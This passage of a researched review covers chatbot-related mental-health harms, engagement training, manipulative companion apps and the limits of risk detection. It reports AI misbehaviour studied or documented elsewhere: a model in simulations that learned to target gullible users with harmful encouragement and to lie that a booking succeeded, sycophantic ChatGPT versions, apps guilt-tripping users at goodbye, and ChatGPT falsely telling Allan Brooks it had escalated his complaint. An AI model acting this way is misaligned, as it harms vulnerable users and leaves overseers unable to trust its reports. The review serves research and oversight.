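Posts expressing sadness or anger over a loss also became more common. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The change in posts was so abrupt that the update is a much more likely cause than a gradual trend in users' lives. The causal evidence is therefore stronger for distress than for delusions or suicide, although the distress was usually less severe.

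Because the percentages are shares of posts, they don't show how many people were distressed. Upset users may have posted more than usual while contented ones stayed silent, which would raise the negative share. A post containing a word like "depressed" is also not a diagnosis. De Freitas suspects that the reaction comes partly from users' circumstances, such as having fewer friends offline, and partly from the design of the apps. He thinks attachment is not a problem in itself and can make people more resilient, but it leaves them exposed to a company's decisions.

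Other studies suggest why some users take such changes so hard. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that active users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend and expected to mourn it more than any other technology. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, 58 users interviewed for a study that Diel and colleagues cite compared their loss to the death of a loved one. They tried to cope by using other chatbots, for example to recreate their companion. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that people's reactions depended partly on how human they considered the companion, whom they held responsible and whether the loss seemed final.

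OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o set off similar reactions. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a study in which about 13% to 17% of posts about the switch contained language of grief or attachment. Posts by people who felt forced to switch were no more likely to contain such language, but they more often demanded rights and choice. In Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal*, four people with AI companions described their loss. Neither the Danish nor the Vanderbilt study reported grief over a companion separately, so it is unclear how often such grief leads people to need treatment.

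Grief and delusion occasionally occur together. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) describes a 35-year-old man with a history of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia who came to believe that OpenAI executives had killed an AI entity called Juliet. He threatened to kill the executives and died after attacking police officers.

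### Why a count of cases gives no rate

A rate needs two numbers:

rate = new cases in a period / people using chatbots in that period

Some of the cases come from lawsuits and support groups, which leave out users who came to no harm. In the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 126 people had used ChatGPT and 15 had used Character.AI, but these counts don't show which product had the higher rate of reports. If ChatGPT had 20 times as many users among the people the reporting form could reach, Character.AI would have the higher rate, because 126 / 20 is about 6, which is less than 15. The rates could also differ because users of one product were more likely to know about the form.

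Studies of patient records don't measure how common these harms are among chatbot users, because their denominator is patients. Bergson and colleagues calculated a prevalence of 0.013% (28 of 215,712), which is the share of mental health patients whose records linked a psychosis to chatbot use. Many of the other patients may never have used a chatbot, and the figure excludes people who became ill but never sought care there. Bergson and colleagues say it converges with OpenAI's estimates for possible psychosis or mania, but those count users and messages in a single week, so the similarity means little.

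For suicide, researchers also need to know how many deaths would have occurred without chatbots. If 1.2 billion users died by suicide at close to the worldwide rate, 10 per 100,000 people a year, there would be about 120,000 deaths a year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of those people would have confided in a chatbot. If chatbots raised the rate by 1%, 1,200 more people would die each year. A list of known cases could not reveal an increase or decrease of that size.

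A better comparison would include patients who use chatbots without apparent harm. In *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users*, Morrin proposes to search anonymised records for how often patients use chatbots, how they use them, and which groups use them most. Even this search would miss patients whose clinicians never recorded chatbot use.

### How closely severe harm follows heavy use

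Many published cases involve very heavy use. Some of the 19 people who shared their logs had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. Semafor describes a 45-year-old woman who considers herself married to a ChatGPT companion and is working with a therapist to cut her use from 15 hours a day to eight. But severe cases with long logs are easier for journalists and lawyers to document, so they may be overrepresented.

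Only 42 of the 185 reports to the Human Line Project (22.7%) clearly described intensive use. The true share is probably higher, because the form for relatives did not ask how many hours the person spent with the chatbot. The Vanderbilt study did not report hours either. Rottenberg's 1,800 pages would come to 10 a day if she wrote to ChatGPT for six months, which is substantial but far from all-day use, so a provider that looked only for users with the longest hours might not have noticed her.

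Buck and Maheux surveyed 846 Americans aged 18 to 25 who had used generative AI. Of the 241 with high scores on a screening questionnaire for psychosis risk, 22.0% used chatbots several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the others. The high scorers were not significantly more likely to have sessions of over half an hour (13.3% against 10.4%). Frequent use may therefore be a better sign of risk than long sessions, though a high score on the questionnaire is only a reason for further assessment.

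Heavy use can also be a symptom. Someone in a manic episode may barely sleep and feel a strong urge to talk, and a chatbot is available all night. Diel and colleagues cite a longitudinal study in which poorer mental health predicted later problematic use, but not the reverse. That study did not concern psychosis or suicide. In someone who is already ill, a sudden rise in use could be an early sign of relapse, a cause of further deterioration, or both.

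## Can training and product design draw vulnerable users in further?

Even if people turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell, its behaviour may affect how long they stay and what they come to believe. That behaviour depends partly on what the company rewards in training and on product features such as memory. In simulations, training on user approval has produced models that manipulate a receptive minority of users. The evidence from real products is more limited, and most of it concerns flattery and time spent on the product rather than lasting harm.

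### How approval becomes a training signal

Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The model writes replies to a prompt, the company scores them, and an update makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply.

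A user's approval usually comes long before the consequences of the advice. Suppose a man who has quarrelled with his sister asks a chatbot whether to cut her off. If the chatbot takes his side, he may press thumbs up within seconds, and the training data will not include any regret he feels a year later. Training on many such ratings makes the chatbot more likely to take the user's side, even if nobody at the company intended it. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations that had apparently misled Claude users received above-average ratings.

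A model can earn even more approval by responding differently to different users. In a hypothetical example, 2% of users want encouragement to gamble, and they rate it 9 out of 10 and a warning only 4. Everyone else rates encouragement 2 and a warning 8. The model gets the highest average rating by encouraging the 2% and warning everyone else.

| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Warns everyone | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 4 = 7.92 |
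| Encourages everyone | 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 2.14 |
| Encourages only the receptive 2% | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02 |

The third strategy scores only 0.10 points higher than the first, but it doesn't lower other users' ratings. Training that raises the average rating therefore favours it, provided the model can distinguish the two groups.

### A model that learns whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether a model would learn this strategy. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In the setting most relevant here, another copy of Llama played users who told a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling, drinking or theft, and it rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations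 as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, the model began to encourage harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and told her how to avoid being noticed.

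The researchers then made only some users receptive. Background notes described these users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were receptive, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while responding appropriately to everyone else.

The model learned to target gullible users without being told who they were. In one variant, the notes said that receptive users liked red and other users liked blue, and the model learned to target people who liked red. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with receptive users and 20% of those with other users. Imperfect targeting can therefore also harm people who would have preferred good advice.

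Average safety scores can miss such behaviour. If a model behaves badly only with 2% of users, a random sample will show a problem in only 2% of conversations. A standard benchmark may not detect the problem at all, because its questions may lack the cues that trigger it. On tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% receptive users scored about the same as the original.

Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, although it improved benchmark scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better, but it backfired when the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. The model trained without this filter learned to lie that the booking had succeeded, and adding the filter led it to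 steer users away from booking instead.

The experiment is good evidence that training on user approval can reward targeted manipulation, but it does not show how often this happens in practice. The researchers chose settings where they expected problems and used language models to simulate the users. The trained models were small by current standards, though the same behaviour appeared in several sizes of Gemma 2, another model family. Companies also combine user approval with other reward signals, which may limit manipulation.

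### Engagement training in real products

Some companies train models directly for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta compared each new model with the previous one in a week-long A/B test, with users randomly assigned to one or the other. Seven of the eight models released after the launch raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users engaged.

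Meta considered data on users' behaviour too noisy to lead the training, so it relied mainly on paid annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. It used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs up, or continue the conversation within ten minutes, to help select examples. It also balanced short and long conversations in the data, partly to retain "power users". Depth is an average, so a few heavy users could account for much of the 19.4% rise. The measure does not show whether anyone was better off.

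Training on user approval does not always prolong conversations. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a model trained to earn "love" reactions began to overuse the phrase "bye, sending love!". The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most strongly trained version. The phrase pleased real users but had little to do with the quality of the answers, and it might even end conversations sooner.

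In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026), the makers of Ash, a mental health chatbot, and a colleague looked for ways to get more users to return without such side effects. They first compared different rewards using simulated users. Rewarding only user agreement produced 95% of the gain in predicted return that a mixture of 26 signals did. But the simulated users wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress, which the researchers interpret as people confiding less rather than feeling better. Rewarding long messages drew out more distress and rumination.

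A model trained on the mixture then ran for three weeks with about 6,700 real users, while a similar group used the existing model. The share of users who returned a week later was 2.6 percentage points higher with the new model. Its users also expressed more insight and positive emotion, so higher retention and better conversations can go together. They agreed with the chatbot more often too, which could reflect either better advice or more flattery. The test did not measure symptoms of depression, so it cannot show whether users became healthier.

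A return visit doesn't necessarily show that a chatbot helped. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), which proposes a way to predict engagement, warns that a user who comes back within six hours may have found the chatbot helpful or may still need an answer.

### The withdrawn ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer training data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

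*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in A/B tests, users preferred the replies of a new version of ChatGPT and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tested the model and thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and flatter users. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company gave the user data more weight than the team's doubts.

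The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained, and one shared a ChatGPT response praising the potential of a "soggy cereal cafe". OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began a full rollback on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI rolled back the update, it returned to a version from late March that was also sycophantic, because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The withdrawn update was available too briefly to explain most harm from long-term use, and these cases do not show how much sycophancy contributed.

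OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to give more weight to testers' impressions. In August 2025 it made a less validating model, GPT-5, the default.

The episode shows that standard measures of user satisfaction can favour a model that its maker later judges unsafe to keep. It is weaker evidence that thumbs-up data was the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly notes that most earlier research on training from human preferences was observational, so it could not separate the effect of the reward from that of the training method.

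### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Some companion chatbots try to keep people talking when they want to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o posed as the user, exchanged four pairs of messages and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or refusing to let them go.

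The audit found manipulation in 59% of replies to users' goodbyes from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. The often-quoted 37% is the average of these five. Flourish, a wellness app, had none, which shows that a companion can let people leave politely. Including it would lower the average to 31%. The audit does not establish that the other companies wrote or trained these replies deliberately, since a model can also learn such lines from fiction and roleplay.

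To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and participants could leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (higher means more likely) |
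|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 70 |

The most effective reply increased the time spent about sixfold, from 16 to 98 seconds. The largest relative increase was in the number of messages, and the paper's headline figure of "up to 14×" does not refer to time. People stayed mainly out of curiosity, while anger led some to write back briefly. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. In a sample of 250 conversations where people wrote again, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

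This is strong evidence that a manipulative reply can delay someone's exit by up to about a minute. It does not show that people come back more often or become dependent, and the participants were paid volunteers who had just started using the companion. Heavy users might encounter such replies more often, since people were more likely to say goodbye in longer conversations. But in a follow-up experiment that tested only the hint, people were no more susceptible after a 15-minute conversation than after a five-minute one.

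### Memory, voice, notifications and paid intimacy

Memory could help a chatbot learn what a particular person likes to hear. OpenAI says that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that there was no evidence of a general increase. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, background notes acted as a memory of the user. But in one variant without notes, where users' opening messages showed who was receptive, the model learned to target receptive people even faster. So turning memory off might not prevent targeting.

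There is more direct evidence about voice. People who tested ChatGPT's expressive voice mode before its release told it "I'll miss you", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But the month-long ChatGPT trial described earlier found no clear effect of voice on loneliness or dependence.

The concern about notifications is partly extrapolated from the farewell study. A message such as "I've been thinking about you" might bring back someone who had decided to spend the evening offline. But the farewell experiments tested only replies in an open conversation, so they cannot show how well such a notification would work.

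Charging for intimacy can reveal existing dependence. A former OpenAI researcher told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when Replika began to charge for erotic messages, some users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal tendencies. This does not show that the charge made them more dependent. A fee might even reduce use, since Smith and colleagues note that some people cannot afford the subscriptions that certain apps require for longer or more complex conversations.

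### What companies gain and risk

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. When De Freitas and colleagues tested the six apps, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai showed advertisements, and all except Flourish sold premium extras. Advertising revenue tends to rise with time spent. With a flat subscription, a heavy user pays no more than a light one and costs more to serve, although attachment may stop them from cancelling. Heavy users are plausibly valuable under these business models, but researchers would need payment and advertising records broken down by amount of use to find out what share of revenue they provide.

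Companies also track different kinds of engagement. Microsoft judged its companion XiaoIce by the number of conversational turns per session, which rose from five in the first version to 23 in the sixth, according to Smith and colleagues. OpenAI has paid more attention to how many people return. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. People who already talk to ChatGPT for hours every day cannot raise that number, but changes meant to attract lighter users, such as a friendlier personality, reach them too.

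Commercial pressure may also have delayed a safeguard. After the ChatGPT trial, OpenAI researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions. They were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not act on the idea for months, until reports of severe harm emerged.

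Many of the same features also help users. Smith and colleagues describe Replika users who were frustrated at having to remind their companion of their names and interests. ChatGPT users' grief over the colder GPT-5 suggests that some valued its predecessor's warmth. A person who returns to a mental health chatbot may be getting help that a single visit could not provide. OpenAI says it tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

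Chatbots do not always do more to keep users talking over time. *When Chatbots Accommodate* examined four weeks of conversations with GPT-4.1 and found that it asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions as the weeks passed. For some kinds of distress, it also set boundaries or referred users to outside help more often. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post warning about future risks, argues that A/B testing has probably had little influence on models so far, because a company learns from each test only whether to accept one proposed update. Meta's results suggest that the influence can be larger when a company also trains its models for engagement.

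Companies also have reasons to avoid harm, including lawsuits and lost customers. Public complaints helped end the April update within days, and people who read the neediest or most coercive farewells were much more inclined to quit the app. These pressures work best when users notice the behaviour and dislike it. The farewell that kept people longest hinted at one more thing to say, and it did not make them significantly more likely to want to quit.

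## How accurately can risky use be detected from conversations?

Language models can label particular behaviours in a conversation fairly well, such as a user letting the chatbot decide whether their anger is justified. Identifying the few users at risk is much harder, because when a condition is rare, even a small error rate produces more false alarms than real cases. Researchers have not yet shown that any of the detectors below predicts later harm.

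### What a provider can observe

A provider has four main kinds of evidence about risky use, and each has gaps.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and hours of use | Very long sessions, chatting through the night | People who depend on short chats; the difference between a contented heavy user and a struggling one |
| Content of messages | Stated distress, attachment or deference | Anything the person never writes, or writes in code; whether a statement is fiction |
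| Change over time | Rising use, a worry that keeps coming back | New users, and people who delete chats or switch accounts; the reason for the change |
| Reply to a direct question | How the person sees their own use | People who skip the question, deny a problem or don't see one |

Hours of use are the easiest signal to record. But when Sharma and colleagues had Claude rate users' reliance, they told it that "extensive use does not equal dependency" and that long conversations and repeated sessions were not evidence of it. The time of day adds only a little information. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, linked the histories of 766 people to their answers on the PHQ-8, a depression symptom questionnaire. People with at least moderate symptoms held 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared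 with 9.7% for everyone else. Insomnia or shift work could explain the difference, and the two groups overlapped too much for late-night use to reveal much about any one person.

Content is more informative, but people don't always write plainly. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, audited 20,000 conversations with the mental health chatbot Ash, whose maker employs most of the researchers. One user had invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in this code, the app's safety classifier did not flag the messages. Across the audit, clinicians confirmed that the classifier missed 80 conversations involving suicide risk or self-harm, although the chatbot itself offered crisis resources in 77 of them.

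Some patterns appear only over time. Sehgal and colleagues point out that a person who discloses more, seeks more support and returns month after month may look ordinary in any single exchange. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) sorted 810 conversations by how the chatbot's concerning behaviour developed within each one. In some it built up gradually, in others it appeared early and persisted, and in others it rose and then subsided. A system that assessed only the worst moment would treat a conversation that had recovered the same as one that was still deteriorating.

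Asking people directly avoids some of this guesswork, but they may see their use differently from researchers. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults' own accounts of depending on AI did not closely match time spent or existing dependence questionnaires. Some people also fill in forms carelessly. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) found that 7.1% of the Ash users they checked had given the same answer to every question on a depression questionnaire. A language model reviewed the transcripts and found statements contradicting the questionnaire score in 10.1% of them.

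### Signs of overreliance in 114 conversations

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They used earlier research to list 14 behaviours that a reader could recognise in a user's messages, such as seeking comfort from the chatbot or claiming that only it can meet their needs. Three to five people independently coded each of the 114 transcripts, and the researchers kept a label only if most of the coders agreed.

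At least one of the behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), but in only 1,243 of the users' 12,726 turns (9.8%). The median among those 72 transcripts was four such turns, and five of them contained 61% of all such turns.

The 63.2% is not a rate of overreliance, because the two most common behaviours were treating the chatbot as a genuine companion and sharing one's private life with it, which are what companion apps are for. Nguyen and colleagues separately coded signs of harm connected to the chatbot, ranging from anger to a divorce, and found them in 12 transcripts (10.5%). A detector that perfectly identified the 72 transcripts with at least one of the 14 behaviours would therefore find visible harm in at most 12 of them, or about 17%.

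The researchers then tested how well three language models with downloadable weights (Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7) could find the behaviours. For each one, a model read a turn, with up to five turns before it and five after, and judged whether the behaviour was present. The main score, F1, combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of real cases that the detector finds:

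F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one combination of model and prompt met the researchers' standard, which included an F1 of 0.70 or higher. The table shows a selection.

| Behaviour | Times coded | Transcripts | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the chatbot as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | 0.70 |
| Depends on it for emotional support | 178 | 16 | 0.78 |
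| Shares private life | 608 | 35 | 0.85 |
| Defers to it on emotional judgments | 87 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Claims that only the chatbot meets their needs | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Sees no need to talk to other people | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Returns compulsively | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two behaviours that no model detected are among the most worrying on the list. But the test included only five examples of one and one example of the other, too few to tell whether the models missed them because they are hard to detect or just because they were rare in this sample.

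Several features of the test favour the detectors. The researchers chose the best combination for each behaviour using the same data on which they measured its performance. The models could also read turns after the one being classified, which a real-time system could not. The test sets contained one positive example for every four negative ones, but most of the behaviours are far rarer in real conversations.

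The effect of that last choice can be large. Suppose a detector for deference to the chatbot has 93% precision and 93% recall in the test, which means it wrongly flags about 1.75% of the negative examples. Deference appears in only 87 of the 12,726 turns in the full set, so the detector would find about 81 real cases and raise about 221 false alarms. Its precision would fall to about 27%. It might do somewhat better in practice, since half of the negative examples in the test were deliberately difficult. Nguyen and colleagues caution against treating their scores as estimates of real-world precision.

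They argue that providers should respond when these behaviours recur and compound, rather than when one appears in isolation. Most of the behaviours are harmless on their own, and none was reliably associated with harm. It mattered how they combined with distress, loss of confidence in one's own judgment or a lack of other support. One woman confided in her chatbot about her boyfriend and gave its advice considerable weight when deciding what to do about the relationship. She also told it she was sad to be venting to an AI because it felt as if she had no one else. A classifier could easily overlook any one of these messages.

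The argument is sensible, but the study did not test it. It used models to label single turns and did not build a detector for patterns. The link with harm comes from a close reading of 12 transcripts. It is also partly built into the coding, because "emotional dependence" is one of the 14 behaviours and "dependency" is one of the harms. Few of the histories were long enough to show how use changed over time. Among the 63 participants whose data had usable timestamps, the median history spanned 0.1 days, or about two and a half hours.

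### Roleplay and fiction

Nguyen and colleagues excluded 41 of their 155 transcripts from the analysis because those transcripts contained only storytelling. In a story, "I can't live without you" may be a character's line and reveal nothing about the user who typed it. The researchers sorted the transcripts by hand, which a provider with millions of conversations cannot do.

Even after this step, the line between fiction and genuine use was blurred. In one message that counted as treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, the user asked for a story about the chatbot's "life as a spy". One of the 12 people with signs of harm was acting out a fictional breakup.

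Detectors that look at the chatbot's side of the conversation have the same difficulty. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for eight behaviours in chatbots' replies, including claims to have emotions and suggestions that the chatbot is better than human company. In a set of Replika conversations, a language model used as a judge flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a physical body. Actions between asterisks, the usual way to write stage directions in roleplay, appeared in 77.1% of the flagged replies and 25.1% of the others. The researchers could not tell whether the judge had mistaken fiction for fact. A reply such as "*hugs you*" might be part of a scene that the user understands as fiction, or it might encourage a lonely person to believe that someone is there.

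Ignoring roleplay would create the opposite error. One of the 19 people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* repeatedly engaged in sexual roleplay with a chatbot. The same person pasted a message into one conversation after another to preserve the chatbot's personality, and the chatbot replied that this had produced "emergent behavior". A filter that discarded the roleplay would have removed part of the evidence that something was wrong. People can also voice real despair through a character. To tell real despair from fiction, a detector may need messages the person wrote outside the story, and some people write none.

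### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 users and wants to find those with heightened emotional attachment to its chatbot. OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, 0.15% of weekly users, gives a base rate, the share of the population with the condition. There would be 1,500 people to find and 998,500 others. Suppose also that the detector finds 90% of the cases and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else:

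true flags = 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350

false flags = 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985

share of flags that are right = 1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

About seven out of eight flagged users would not have the condition, even though the detector classifies 99% of users correctly. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

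The same effect appears in real data. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians review 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations without seeing the detector's results. Six of them (1%) involved suicide or self-harm. The detector, a language model, flagged all six, but it also flagged five of the other 594 (a false positive rate of 0.84%), so only 6 of its 11 flags were right. With the same error rates in a population with a base rate of 0.15%, about 15% of its flags would be right. Because there were only six cases, the share it would catch in general is also uncertain (95% confidence interval 54% to 100%).

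A provider can reduce false flags by requiring a second signal before counting someone as at risk. If the second signal is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, 81% of people at risk trigger both (0.90 × 0.90), but only 0.01% of others do (0.01 × 0.01). About 92% of the remaining flags are then correct, but the provider misses 285 people at risk instead of 150.

The improvement depends on the two signals' errors being independent, as the next table shows. In the last two rows, some of the second signal's errors are the same as the first's.

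| Rule | True flags | False flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal only | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Both signals, independent errors | 1,215 | 100 | 92% |
| Both signals, second repeats 10% of the first's false flags | 1,215 | 999 | 55% |
| Both signals, second repeats half of them | 1,215 | 4,993 | 20% |

Two classifiers' errors are rarely independent in practice, because both usually process the same text. A song lyric about heartbreak may trigger false positives in both a classifier for affection and one for dependence. Both are also more prone to false positives in long conversations. Classifiers built on similar language models may also share weaknesses and so miss the same people.

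Flags tend to cluster. When Akpinar and colleagues ran their detector on 705 conversations from people who had experienced delusions, pairs of different behaviours appeared in the same reply 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as expected by chance. Each behaviour was also more likely to appear in a reply if it had appeared in the previous one. Much of this clustering may reflect the chatbot's actual behaviour, since a chatbot that claims to be conscious may also claim feelings. But a second flag still adds less information than it seems to.

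Recurring patterns can also mislead. Someone who plays the same romantic story every night will trigger the same false flag every night, and after a month the record will look like strong evidence. Repetition helps rule out random errors, such as a misread joke, but not errors with a lasting cause. A second signal is most useful when it fails for different reasons than the first, so there is a case for combining message content with, for example, the person's answer to a simple question.

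### The Allan Brooks transcripts

Accurate detection helps little if nobody acts on the result. In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the exchange ran to more than a million words and 300 hours. Brooks stopped believing the delusion after about three weeks, with help from Google's chatbot Gemini.

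Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission, using classifiers that OpenAI had developed in its research with MIT and released publicly. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. Adler told Fortune that OpenAI could have detected the excessive validation but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

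The figures don't show that these classifiers could have distinguished Brooks from other users, because Adler applied them to a conversation that he already knew had gone badly wrong. The study of the 19 harmed users' logs found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, but it had no comparison group of ordinary users. If ChatGPT was agreeing this readily with everyone at the time, the classifiers would have revealed a fault in the model but not which users were at risk. That would still have been useful, because a company can correct a sycophantic model without identifying vulnerable users.

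Brooks's hours of use and his complaints were also warning signs, and detecting them needed no classifier. He spent three hundred hours on ChatGPT in about three weeks, or around 14 hours a day. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how Brooks told ChatGPT that the conversation should be reported to OpenAI. ChatGPT answered that it was escalating the matter and later that it had submitted "multiple critical flags", but it could do neither. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the "severe psychological impact" on him, and a reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. Further messages brought more generic advice.

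Adler recommends that companies make sure their chatbots describe their abilities honestly and that support teams can handle such reports. In response to his findings, OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. The case shows that a provider can have a long record of worrying messages and an explicit complaint from the user and still not respond to the problem, though it does not show how often this happens.

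### Detectors tested against clinical measures

A few researchers have tested detectors against clinical questionnaires, not just against other people's labels. Sehgal and colleagues tried to predict from the language in people's ChatGPT histories whether they had at least moderate symptoms of depression. Their best model had an AUROC of 0.591, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen person with such symptoms above a randomly chosen person without them. Guessing would score 0.5. Of the people the model flagged, 34% had such symptoms, compared with about 25% of the whole sample, and it missed about half of the people who had them. The researchers concluded that the model was too weak for screening.

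Tieleman and colleagues, who work for Ash's maker, did much better. They trained a language model to estimate scores on the PHQ-9, a similar questionnaire, from a user's first week of conversations. On 422 people outside the training data, it reached 0.88 on the same measure. It flagged 92% of those at or above the usual cutoff for depression, and 91% of its flags were right.

However, about 80% of the people in that test were above the cutoff, so a program that flagged everyone would have been right 80% of the time. The model also wrongly flagged 36% of those below the cutoff. If only 10% of people were above it, about 22% of the model's flags would be correct at the same error rates. The model was especially poor at identifying users with minimal symptoms, placing only one of the 29 in the correct range.

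The two studies used different methods, and the difference between their apps probably matters too. People open Ash to talk about their mood, whereas even among ChatGPT users with more symptoms, only 5.7% of conversations were about mental health. A detector that works in a therapy app may fail in an assistant chatbot, where a depressed person might mostly ask about unrelated topics such as spreadsheets.

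Other detectors have been tested only against human judgments of the conversations. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), experts labelled 499 of 662 multi-turn conversations unsafe, a far higher share than in ordinary use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* used a language model that agreed with human annotators (kappa 0.57) almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.61), but the researchers did not design it to find delusional conversations in general. Averaged across its eight behaviours, 86% of the Microsoft detector's flags were correct and it found 76% of cases, on a test set chosen to contain many of them.

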